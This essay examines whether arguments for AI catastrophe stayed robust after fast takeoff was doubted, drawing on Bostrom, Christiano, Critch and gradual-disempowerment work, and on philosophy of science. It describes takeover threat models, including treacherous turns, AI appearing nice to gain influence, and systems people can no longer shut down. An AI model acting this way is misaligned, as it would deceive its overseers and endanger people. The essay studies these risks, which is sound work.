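# AI catastrophe arguments after fast takeoff: robust or unfalsifiable?

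## How did the case for AI catastrophe change when fast takeoff was dropped?

The case for AI catastrophe is a family of arguments that advanced AI may well lead to human extinction or to people permanently losing control over their future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the early version at greatest length in *Superintelligence* (2014). In that version, AI goes quickly or abruptly from below human ability to far above it, leaving no time to correct mistakes. By the end of the 2010s, several prominent researchers no longer expected such a sudden change. They were still worried, though sometimes about a somewhat different danger.

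Takeoff is the transition from AI that can do roughly what a capable person can, such as the work of a good software engineer, to superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. A superintelligent AI would outperform every engineering firm on Earth. A chess engine is not superintelligent, because it beats the world champion only at chess.

A fast takeoff takes days to months, so people have little time to learn and respond. A slow takeoff takes years, and weaker but already powerful systems change the world before the most powerful ones arrive. Speed is different from discontinuity, which is a jump in ability well above the earlier trend. Bacteria that double every twenty minutes will overrun a dish within a day without any jump in their growth curve. The atomic bomb was a jump in explosive power, because a fission chain reaction either sustains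 itself or doesn't.

The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is the intelligence explosion, an idea from the mathematician I. J. Good. *The Problem* describes it as a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, and the improved AI makes the next improvement faster. The loop would have started if, for example, an AI halved the time its makers need to build a successor, and the successor halved it again.

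The argument needs misalignment as well as speed, because speed alone does no harm. An AI is misaligned if it pursues aims its makers did not intend, as when trainers reward a system for pleasing its users and it learns to flatter them. The result must also be a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future, rather than something like a week-long blackout. Humans would have lost control in this sense if they survived but could never again overrule the systems that ran the world's armies and factories.

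### What fast takeoff did in the early argument

A fast takeoff would take away the chance to correct errors. Engineers mostly get things right by building them, watching them fail and building them again, and they can't do that if disaster follows days after the first serious system. In a slow takeoff, according to a textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, people who find that their safety methods don't work can change them before the systems become much stronger.

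Fast takeoff also meant that one system could get far ahead of every rival. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of the next. If takeoff lasts a week, the leader has superintelligence while the rival has nothing comparable, but if it lasts eight years, the rival stays close behind throughout. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* combines the two effects in describing an AI that takes control of the world before any human can react. It contrasts this with AI that improves gradually over decades, which would call for a very different approach.

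People were arguing about whether to expect a fast takeoff well before Bostrom's book. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is a sound effect for an AI improving itself very quickly.) Yudkowsky expected the takeoff to last weeks or hours and to happen in one place, without the rest of the economy taking part.

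His argument rested on the difference between a process that designs things and the things it designs. Animals almost never change how natural selection works, and human science has not yet redesigned the brain. So on his account, the products in the history of life have improved at an accelerating rate while the process that makes them has hardly changed. An AI that understood and could rewrite its own design would be different, because its output would change the system producing it. He granted that a weak AI would get nowhere, much like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. He answered the objection that each further gain might take exponentially more effort by arguing that evolution had applied roughly constant pressure to the human line and had not needed exponentially more time for each increment.

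Hanson asked his readers to imagine a company, UberTool, whose tools improve one another so well that it plans to work in secret until it can emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Despite this insight and an enormous head start, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed without displacing any competitors. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as the few big ones.

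Hanson also checked Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the designing process matter most, the arrival of humans should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did. Hanson estimated that all three raised it by similar amounts. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was reading too much into what he had said. He thought Engelbart differed from the first humans largely in how directly a competitor's output becomes its own input.

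A small agreement in the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky matters more for the later history than who won, which I would not try to judge from an analogy with Engelbart. Hanson listed factors that let one competitor pull far ahead of the rest, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, and factors that hold it back, such as leaks of information to rivals. After Hanson reworded a sentence Yudkowsky had objected to, Yudkowsky accepted every item as bearing on why, how much and how soon people need to worry about an AI's values. So both men treated the shape of takeoff as a reason to be more or less concerned. Hanson thought a local takeoff was unlikely but still approved of somebody working on it.

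Bostrom gave the argument a formula. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to his chapter on takeoff for an online reading group, he wrote:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom called the point where the system itself starts to supply most of the effort crossover. How intelligence grows after that depends on recalcitrance. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence, *I*, and recalcitrance stays constant, then d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, which is exponential growth. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to *I*, growth is linear. If it falls as 1/*I*, then d*I*/d*t* = *kI*², and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time.

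Bostrom thought recalcitrance was likely to fall because, for instance, a human-level machine might read the whole internet, or its owners might buy it more hardware. One difficulty, raised in the discussion in *Superintelligence 6*, is why a machine would reach human level without already having used up those easy gains.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs into slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, though he could not rule out a slow one. He wrote that in a fast takeoff, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost."

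### Christiano's slow takeoff

In "Takeoff Speeds" (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for slow takeoff and offered a test for it. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, his test counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year it takes about 23 years. The word "complete" matters because any four years of growth that include a one-year doubling will also meet the four-year threshold.

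His reason was that before anyone has incredibly powerful AI, someone will have very powerful AI that is already speeding up the economy. He put the gap between the two at years rather than months or decades. "Slow" is a slightly misleading word, because on his view AI transforms the world earlier than it does on the fast view.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out a weakness in Christiano's test, which is that AI can develop gradually and still barely affect world output until late. Suppose AI produces a thousandth of world output and its output grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows at 3%. After two years, world output is up only about 16%. It then grows by about 80% in the third year and more than fivefold in the fourth. AI output grew at the same rate throughout, but the test would class this takeoff as fast.

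Bostrom and Christiano also disagree less than the labels "fast" and "slow" suggest, so some of what looks like a dropped premise is a change in terminology. Christiano's gap of years falls inside Bostrom's *moderate* category, which Bostrom considered likely. The comparison is inexact, because Bostrom's scale starts at human-level AI while Christiano's tracks the economy.

### Adamczewski's map

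Tom Adamczewski, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the fullest early account of the change in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019). He wrote that Bostrom's argument focuses on misalignment, assumes a discontinuous jump, and concludes that catastrophe is likely. He argued that several steps in the argument depend on the jump. It lets a single system gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough power to dominate the world. It also rules out trial and error, and it makes possible a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once it is strong. Without a jump, weaker and clumsier systems would presumably try deception first, and people would catch some of them.

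He then looked at which features later authors kept, among them Christiano and Katja Grace, the researcher who founded AI Impacts.

| Argument | Misalignment is the source | Assumes a jump | How bad the outcome is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Yes | Yes, as Adamczewski reads him | Catastrophe is likely |
| Christiano and Grace | Yes | No | Human values fade from prominence; they seem to leave open whether this is existential |
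| Misuse, great-power war, values eroding under competition | No | No | Rarely existential in scale |

The last column shows that, on this map, the conclusion had changed as of 2019. Authors who gave up the jump mostly claimed something weaker or vaguer, and they argued it in less detail than Bostrom had. Some accounts do describe slow takeoffs that end in outright disaster, but anyone who says that the premise was dropped and the conclusion stayed unchanged needs to specify whose conclusion they mean.

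Adamczewski also complained that nobody could tell which argument had led people to work on AI risk. Some might think a jump is probable, and some might have reasons that don't involve a jump. Others might think a jump is improbable but see no other way to affect the distant future. Still others might give a jump a chance of perhaps 20% and think that is enough to justify preparing for it. Evidence against a jump should make this last group less worried, but it should have little effect on people whose reasons don't involve a jump.

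### Did *Superintelligence* need a jump?

Some people dispute that Bostrom's book relied on discontinuity. His claims that an intelligent system could have almost any aim, and that most aims would give it a reason to gather power, hold at any speed of progress. His defenders say his only claim about speed was that progress would become extremely quick once machines could do whatever people can. Critics reply that most of the book concerns a single project that gains power over everybody else, which a project can hardly do without surging ahead. Hanson made much the same criticism in his review. Bostrom's comparison of humanity to children playing with a bomb also fits gradual progress poorly, because people would handle less dangerous systems first.

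Bostrom's chapter on takeoff partly supports each side. His curve shows ability rising without a jump, steadily at first, then faster around human level and faster again at crossover. But he also allowed for an abrupt rise if one last insight arrived when everything else was ready. His argument requires a lead that nobody can close in time, and either a jump or a short, smooth takeoff could produce one.

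Sammy Martin, who has written on takeoff, made this point more generally in reply to the philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill had said that many of the most prominent people no longer pushed Bostrom's arguments. Martin argued that people had conflated speed with discontinuity, and that the old and new arguments differ less once the two are separated. In his view, the intelligence explosion means that human-level AI is sufficient for very rapid progress. Christiano accepted that too, and said that people in the field roughly agreed on it. They disagreed about what happens before AI reaches human level. A jump requires self-improvement to go from impossible to possible at some threshold, whereas in the continuous version AI speeds up research a little, then more, so human-level AI arrives sooner. Martin concluded that the field had lost confidence in the jump but kept its other basic assumptions.

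He seems right about growth, but it is less clear that this rescues the argument for catastrophe, because a continuous takeoff, even a quick one, provides weaker systems to learn from. Anyone who still expects disaster has to explain why those lessons would come too late or not carry over, an explanation that Bostrom's fast scenario didn't require.

The case for AI catastrophe can change across the literature without any one person changing their argument. Christiano wrote in 2018 that he felt he did not really understand the fast-takeoff view, so he does not seem to have been giving it up. Yudkowsky was still disputing Christiano's essay in 2021, and *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes critics who say that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, still assumes a sharp threshold. Showing that a particular person changed their argument requires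 evidence from that person's own record.

### Two readings

One reading is that the conclusion persisted because it is robust. Misaligned AI might take over in a week through one runaway system, or over ten years through many systems that people have come to depend on. If the arguments for these routes are independent, rejecting the fast one should lower the estimated risk of catastrophe but not eliminate it. On this reading, later authors found dangers that the early focus on speed had hidden.

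The other reading is that the conclusion came first. People became convinced that AI would end in catastrophe, and when one premise stopped looking plausible, they or others who shared the conviction found another that supported the same conclusion. They would have treated sudden progress as dangerous because it was sudden, but since progress was gradual, they locate the danger in gradual dependence or in a threshold still to come. On this reading, the variety of the arguments adds little support, because these people would have kept the conclusion and found some argument for it whatever the evidence.

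## What separates a robust conclusion from one that nothing can move?

People stopped expecting a fast takeoff but went on expecting catastrophe, which could mean that their conclusion is robust or that it is unfalsifiable. A robust conclusion still follows without one of its premises because it has other support that doesn't depend on that premise. An unfalsifiable claim is one that no obtainable observation would count against. The two can look alike because both survive the loss of a premise. Philosophers and scientists have faced the same problem in biology, physics and astronomy, and their answers suggest five tests.

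### Why agreement counts for something

The population biologist Richard Levins wrote in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) that a faithful model of several interacting species might need a hundred simultaneous equations, and that many of the quantities in them would each take a lifetime to measure. Biologists therefore simplify, and then they can't always tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplification.

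Levins's remedy was to study the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models agree, the result probably doesn't come from any one simplification. Levins called such a result robust, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Philosophers call the method robustness analysis.

One of his examples was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. He derived it from one model with two possible environments and another with a continuous range of them. Both models assumed that evolution moves towards the best available design, so he built a third around the inheritance of a single gene with two variants, and derived the same claim from it.

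In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), the philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea of robustness from models to any way of finding something out, including the senses. People trust that a table is there partly because they feel its edges where they see them, and few illusions could fool sight and touch in the same way.

Wimsatt also gave the arithmetic. If an argument has *m* steps, each with an independent chance *p* of being wrong, then the whole argument succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*. Ten steps with a 5% chance of error each give about 60%. Separate arguments for one conclusion work the other way, because all of them have to fail before the support is gone. If each fails with probability *q*, all *m* fail with probability *q*^*m*. So three independent arguments that each have a 40% chance of failing will all fail only 6.4% of the time. Refute one of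 the three and the figure rises to 16%. (These are chances that the support fails. A conclusion can be true even if every argument for it is bad.)

He used the same picture to explain how a scientific theory can survive a contradiction. Results that depend on the contradictory assumptions lose their support, and so do the results that depend on those, until the collapse reaches a result with independent support. That result survives with one less source of support.

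### How agreement can mislead

Levins also gave an example of a result that isn't robust, and it is a slightly awkward one for his method, because two models agreed on it. The claim was that a species that breeds faster will have a smaller average population. It follows from a standard equation for population growth,

d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(*K* − *x*)/*K*

where *x* is the population, *r* its natural rate of increase and *K* the number the environment can support. Another biologist derived the same result from a system of many predators and prey with no *K* in it. But in both cases a high *r* speeds up the crash when the population is too large as well as the growth when it is small, and nobody had meant *r* to do that.

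Levins noted that adding a term −*px*, to represent outside predators, can reverse the result. The population then settles at *K*(1 − *p*/*r*), which increases with *r*. With *K* at 1,000 and *p* at 0.1, a species with *r* = 0.2 settles at 500 and one with *r* = 0.5 settles at 800.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, criticized the method in general. If several models all imply a result and one of them is known to be true, then the result is true. But if every model is false, or nobody knows whether any of them is true, their agreement doesn't show that the result is true. They added that models built on a common biological assumption can't be independent of one another, even though Levins called them independent.

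Levins replied in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993) that most useful models are partly true and partly false. He considered models that share a part, *C*, and differ in other parts, *V*₁, *V*₂ and so on. If *C* combined with each *V* implies the result, and the *V*s cover every possibility, then *C* alone implies it. In practice the *V*s rarely cover every possibility, but the wider their range, the more confidence we can have that *C* is responsible for the result. Levins agreed that observation is also needed, both to choose *C* and to test what follows from it.

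This seems right to me as a defence of the method, but it claims less than the slogan about truth. Agreement can show which assumption a result depends on, but not whether that assumption is true. Suppose misaligned AI leads to catastrophe whether takeoff is fast or slow. Then the conclusion depends only on what the two versions of the argument share, and takeoff speed doesn't matter to it.

A shared assumption can also go unnoticed for years. Wimsatt's example was group selection, in which a trait spreads because it helps whole groups to survive or multiply. The biologist Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models of it, by both supporters and critics of the idea, and almost all implied that it should rarely matter in nature. But in Wade's own experiments with flour beetles, group selection overwhelmed individual selection across a wide range of conditions, even when the two acted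 in opposite directions.

Wade re-examined the models and found five unrealistic assumptions that many of them shared. Every model made at least three, and five of the models made all five. Each assumption on its own made group selection look weaker. One let groups differ in how long they lasted but not in how fast they reproduced, though differences in reproduction have much more effect. Wimsatt blamed a habit of thinking of groups as mere collections of individuals, which could bias the models even if the modellers had no preferred answer.

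Arguments that share an assumption are much more likely to fail together. Suppose the three arguments from before, each still with a 40% chance of failing, all depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false. The chance that all three fail is then about 21% instead of 6.4%. Refuting one of them on unrelated grounds raises it only to 25%. So if losing an argument barely changes our confidence in a conclusion, there may be plenty of good arguments left, or the arguments may all depend on the same assumption.

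### Ruling out the rival explanation

The philosopher Jonah Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), thinks that independence is the wrong thing to demand. His main example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in liquid. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw it in pollen grains from one species. He suspected that the grains' unusual shape was the cause, so he tried other pollens, and they moved too. To test whether the cause was some vital force in living matter, he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they also moved.

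These experiments were nearly identical, so a fault in one would probably have affected the others, and on most definitions they weren't independent. They were still good evidence, because each new one ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. By the early twentieth century physicists had ruled out enough explanations to conclude that the liquid itself was moving, as Einstein's molecular theory implied.

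Suppose that, after the pollen experiments, someone assigns a 30% probability to motion within the liquid as the cause, 50% to a vital force and 20% to everything else. Powdered stone should move if the liquid is responsible, but not if a vital force is. Seeing the stone move rules out the vital force and raises the probability of motion within the liquid to at least 60%. On Schupbach's account, a hypothesis gains more support when the rival ruled out was plausible and had fitted the earlier evidence well.

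When several people offer different arguments for one conclusion, they may have started with the conclusion and looked for arguments afterward. Another argument from the same people does little to rule that out. An argument from someone who had expected the opposite is stronger evidence, as is a calculation whose answer nobody knew in advance.

### Rescuing a theory

The arguments about AI catastrophe also changed over time, as people dropped one premise and added others. The philosopher Imre Lakatos is more useful for thinking about that change. In a 1970 essay, he addressed a problem with Karl Popper's view that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observation. The problem is that scientists never test a theory in isolation. An astronomer who uses Newton's laws to predict a planet's position also assumes that she knows about every large body nearby and that her telescope works.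 If the planet turns up somewhere else, she can keep the laws and change one of the other assumptions.

Lakatos imagined an astronomer who finds a planet off the course that Newton's theory predicts. The astronomer blames a second planet, too small to see. A bigger telescope shows nothing, so he blames a cloud of dust for hiding the second planet. A satellite finds no dust, so he blames a magnetic field for disturbing the satellite's instruments. Each step is something a competent scientist might do, and he never has to admit that Newton was wrong.

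Lakatos accepted that scientists may protect a core claim by changing their other assumptions, which he called auxiliary hypotheses. He considered such a change progressive if it predicts something new, and better still if tests confirm the prediction. He considered it degenerating if it only absorbs a failure that has already happened. He set no deadline for giving up a degenerating theory, because some theories recover. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a deadline, scientists can't use the standard to decide when to give up a theory, and his objection is hard to answer completely.

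Two episodes in the history of astronomy show the difference, and the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier was central to both. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from its calculated path. Le Verrier kept Newton's laws, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and worked out where that planet should be. In September 1846 Johann Galle, observing from Berlin, found Neptune within a degree of the predicted position on his first night of searching.

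In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun was shifting by about 38 arcseconds a century (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more than the known planets could explain. He again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit, and a country doctor soon claimed to have seen a planet crossing the Sun. Astronomers called it Vulcan and looked for it for decades, particularly during eclipses, without a confirmed sighting. Some instead proposed matter that would be harder to see, such as a haze of dust. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the shift without any extra matter.

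Neptune and Vulcan were both proposed as unseen planets to protect Newton's theory of gravity, and both proposals gave astronomers somewhere to look. Nobody could have told from the logic of the proposals that Neptune existed and Vulcan didn't. Vulcan was a respectable idea in 1859 and became a bad one only as searches failed to find it. So the fact that somebody rescued a theory is weak evidence against it. It matters more whether the rescue exposed the theory to a new check, and how that check came out.

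Einstein's success makes it harder to say what counts as a "new" prediction, because astronomers had known about Mercury's orbit for half a century. Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos, argued that a known fact can count as a new prediction if the theorist didn't use it to build the theory.

### Five tests

The tests apply to any conclusion that has outlived one of its premises.

1. Is the remaining support independent of the lost premise? Arguments that look different may still share it, as the group-selection models shared their assumptions. Somebody has to write out what each argument assumes and check that the lost premise isn't still in there under another name.
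2. Did confidence fall by as much as the lost premise had contributed? With three independent arguments that each have a 40% chance of failing, the chance that at least one holds is about 94%. It should drop to 84% when one goes. Staying at 94% would be a mistake, and so would dropping to zero.
3. Is it still the same conclusion? Levins's models supported one another because they led to the same theorem. An argument that people will slowly lose influence doesn't replace a failed argument that they will all die.
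4. Does the revised argument make new, checkable predictions? They should be predictions that a rival view wouldn't make as confidently, and somebody has to be able to check them.
5. Did the new support exist before the old premise came under pressure? If it did, nobody invented it to save the conclusion. Failing this test is not fatal, since Le Verrier thought of Neptune in order to solve a problem for Newton, and Neptune was there.

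Some of these tests bear more directly than others on whether a conclusion is true. A prediction that comes true is evidence about the world, while how far people lowered their confidence and when they thought of an argument are facts about those people. If they did badly on those two tests, a reader has reason to distrust their numbers and look at the arguments directly.

A conclusion can also pass some tests and fail others. Suppose a surveyor tells a couple that a flood has an 80% chance of destroying a house within thirty years. His main reason is a crumbling dam upstream, and he says that without that danger his estimate would be 30%. Engineers then rebuild the dam so that it no longer poses a danger. The surveyor still says 80%, now citing the risk that the river will burst its banks in heavy rain.

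His evidence about the river doesn't depend on the dam, and it was already in his first report, so he passes tests 1 and 5. He is talking about the same disaster, which satisfies test 3. He also passes test 4, because he now predicts that water will reach the garden wall the next time 100 millimetres of rain falls in a day. But he fails test 2 badly, since by his own account he should now say 30%. (If he had switched to an 80% chance of a damp cellar, the number might be right, but he would have failed test 3.)

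His claim is falsifiable, because a dry garden after that much rain would count against it. But the 80% isn't robust, because most of it came from the dam. The couple should still worry about the river, though at 30% they might reasonably buy the house.

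## Do fast and slow takeoff both end in catastrophe?

Someone who has given up on fast takeoff can still expect catastrophe if the speed makes no difference. The argument goes like this:

1. Takeoff will be either fast or slow.
2. A fast takeoff ends in catastrophe.
3. A slow takeoff ends in catastrophe.
4. So takeoff ends in catastrophe.

The argument is valid, meaning the conclusion must be true if the first three statements are. Similarly, if a guest will miss a wedding whether she travels by train or by car, we can conclude that she will miss it without knowing which she will choose.

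Few people are certain of statements 2 and 3, so the argument needs probabilities. Write D for catastrophe, F for a fast takeoff and S for a slow one, and let P(D|F) be the probability of catastrophe if takeoff is fast. Then

P(D) = P(F)P(D|F) + P(S)P(D|S)

Suppose someone thinks fast and slow takeoff are equally probable, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.6 if takeoff is fast and 0.2 if it is slow. (These figures are only for illustration.) The sum is

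P(D) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40

The slow branch contributes 0.10, a quarter of the total. If this person became certain that takeoff would be slow, their estimate would fall to 0.2, which is still a serious risk, slightly higher than that of one round of Russian roulette. But it would be wrong to say that catastrophe is likely either way, because that would require both conditional probabilities to be above a half.

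Statement 1 also omits the possibility of no takeoff at all. Suppose the same person gives that a probability of 0.3, expects no AI catastrophe in that case, and splits the remaining 0.7 equally between fast and slow takeoff. The total probability of catastrophe drops from 0.40 to 0.28.

"Slow" covers very different futures too. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Clearly superhuman AI follows within another year. A government would have far less time to respond to that than to a thirty-year change, but a single figure for P(D|S) averages over both.

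### How a slow takeoff could end in disaster

The argument for catastrophe is simpler if takeoff is fast. A misaligned system gets far ahead of people and every rival before anyone can correct it, and then it takes control. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2023) adds that any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, could be enough for AI to outperform people quickly. This is a reason to expect a fast takeoff, but it does little to show that a slow one would also end in catastrophe, which would have to happen through different mechanisms.

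Christiano described two of them in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first arises because trial and error works best on goals that people can measure. A police force can find out by experiment how to reduce reported crime more easily than how to reduce actual crime, because discouraging victims from coming forward also lowers the reported figure. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so it widens the gap between what people can measure and what they want.

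For a while people notice these failures and choose better measures. Then choosing them becomes too complicated, and people hand the job to AI systems that also pursue something measurable. Countries that slow this process fall behind economically and militarily. People do get richer for some time, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared the result to delegating the world's work to 100 billion new employees. Almost everyone doing the work would then oppose a return to the old arrangement, and together they would be powerful enough to prevent it.

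Christiano's second mechanism is closer to the old story. Training tries out an enormous number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. Some of these behaviors may involve seeking influence, and a system that wants influence has a good reason to score well. Testing for niceness may not help, since seeming nice then becomes the best way to gain influence.

He did not know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, which makes them more likely. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

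If influence-seekers did become common, they would make themselves useful until society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off the collapse. The cause would be a change in what the systems gain by continuing to cooperate, which doesn't require a jump in any system's abilities. Smaller failures would probably come first, but Christiano warned that if people dealt with those well, they might never get a medium-sized warning. A good record of fixing small failures is therefore less reassuring than it looks.

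In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued that a single project could still take over. He accepted Christiano's picture of an industrial revolution running 10 to 100 times faster than the first. He argued that during the original one, a country thirty years ahead of everybody else could have conquered the world. A lead of three years should therefore be enough at 10 times the speed, and about four months at 100 times. A project that hoarded its discoveries could perhaps keep such a lead, because spying and leaks would not speed up as much. He estimated at least a 30% chance that some project would be able to take over.

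In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo later said that this argument was wrong because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival discovers 100 a year. The project is three years ahead. If progress speeds up tenfold and the rival discovers 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas give the project a lead of less than four months. The lead needed for conquest has shrunk from thirty years to three, but the project's actual lead has also shrunk tenfold.

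So keeping a three-year lead through a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as growing a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century. Kokotajlo still thought a takeover was possible if one company did about 30% of the important research. But he now found most plausible a version of Christiano's second scenario, in which many AI systems turn against people together.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described disasters with no single culprit in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his first story, companies buy software that does the work of managers, and companies that don't buy it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until they can mine, build and manufacture without anyone else. Critch called this network the Production Web. It sells people cheap goods, so regulators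 struggle to show that it does harm. By the time people agree that its aims conflict with their survival, they depend on its factories and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

Critch retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves to keep up. In a much faster version, automated organizations have deals with almost every major company after five months. Humanity dies out each time because the pressure to produce more is always there. Levins varied the details of his models in much the same way, and Critch's retellings have the same limitation. They show that his ending depends on competition, but not that competition would really lead to extinction.

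Christiano doubted that it would, and asked why a company would go on like this if its AI managers served its shareholders, who also need food. He thought that looking after people would cost very little. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99% of her income, while another reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. If each owner's wealth grows at a rate proportional to what she reinvests, the second owner's share of total wealth falls by only about a third while the economy grows ten-thousandfold.

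Critch replied that boards would tell their AI managers to stop checking with them, because checking was slow and their competitors had stopped. Every board might wish the others would slow down. He put the chance that such a race would cause human extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with about 3% at most for a takeover by a single system. On his estimates, most of the danger did not depend on one AI getting far ahead.

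Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, moved furthest from the early argument. They assumed no jump in ability and no plot by the AI systems. They began by asking why economies and governments serve people at all. They attributed this partly to people's votes and purchases, but more to societies' need for human work. For over a century, about 60% of American output has gone to pay for labour. Governments need citizens who pay taxes, and even a dictator needs people to staff his police.

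If AI does their work more cheaply, people lose their wages, and with them most of their influence over what the economy produces. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compared such a government to states that live on oil, which tend to depend less on the public. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, but it was already a democracy when it found oil. An automated force might also obey an order to fire on a crowd, which human police and soldiers can refuse.

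Fixing one part of this can make another worse. For example, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but then people would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues think solving misalignment in individual systems would not be enough, because this could all happen even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

### Does having many routes make disaster likely?

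The AI-risk researcher Kaj Sotala gave this style of argument its general form in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018): "A or B or C could happen", where any of them could have bad consequences. He worried that discussing only one detailed scenario invites critics to attack its details and overlook the other scenarios.

He therefore listed alternatives for each part of the story. An AI might escape, or its owners might release it to make money. It might be superintelligent, or merely very good at something dangerous, such as biological warfare. There might be one system or many. In one of his examples, several weak AI systems attack even though they will probably lose, because each expects a stronger rival to appear if it waits.

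A long list of routes to catastrophe is useful for planning, but its length is weak evidence of the total risk. Adding a very unlikely route barely raises the total, and routes can overlap. For example, Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, noted that an AI that had gained power gradually might also find a way to become much more capable. If two routes each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening is 20% if they never happen together and 10% if they always do.

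Nate Soares of MIRI argues that survival, rather than ruin, has many requirements. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he writes that most possible outcomes end in ruin, and puts the probability of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He thinks survival requires people to solve the technical problem of alignment, find a way to deploy AI that prevents others from destroying the world, and have organizations that can carry this out. If each of the three has an independent 45% chance, all three succeed about 9% of the time, leaving a 91% chance of ruin.

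The result depends heavily on the three successes being independent. A world competent enough to solve alignment would probably run its laboratories better too. If the first success has a 45% chance and raises the chance of each of the others to 80%, the chance of ruin falls to about 71%. The result also depends heavily on all three successes being necessary. If people could fail at one, notice, and try again, multiplying the probabilities would exaggerate the danger.

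### What the routes share

The routes differ in what they need and in where they end.

| Route | Needs misaligned AI systems? | Needs one project or AI far ahead? | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Yes | Usually | Takeover, probably extinction |
| Measurable targets | Yes, in a mild form | No | People lose influence |
| Influence-seeking systems | Yes | No | Sudden loss of control |
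| A hoarded lead | Yes, if an AI is to take over | Yes | One project or AI could rule the world |
| Production Web | Disputed | No | Extinction |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | No | People lose influence, perhaps their lives |

Misalignment appears in most rows of the table. A reliable way to make AI systems do what their owners wanted would undermine most of those rows, and the case would then rest largely on gradual disempowerment. Christiano objected that the Production Web also seems to require misaligned AI.

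All six arguments in the table depend on people failing to correct what is going wrong. A fast takeoff leaves them no time to do so. Authors who describe a slow takeoff have to explain why people don't fix the problem when they have years to do it and, in most of these stories, can see that something is wrong. Christiano thinks the fixes become too complicated, while Critch blames competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to influence the governments and public opinion that might have restrained them.

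The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks that explanations of this kind leave out most of what societies do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) examines gradual disempowerment and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He found that both scenarios include feedback that worsens the danger but none that restrains it, and that society slides towards catastrophe in them without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organize against AI, and others to organize against them, well before AI is in charge.

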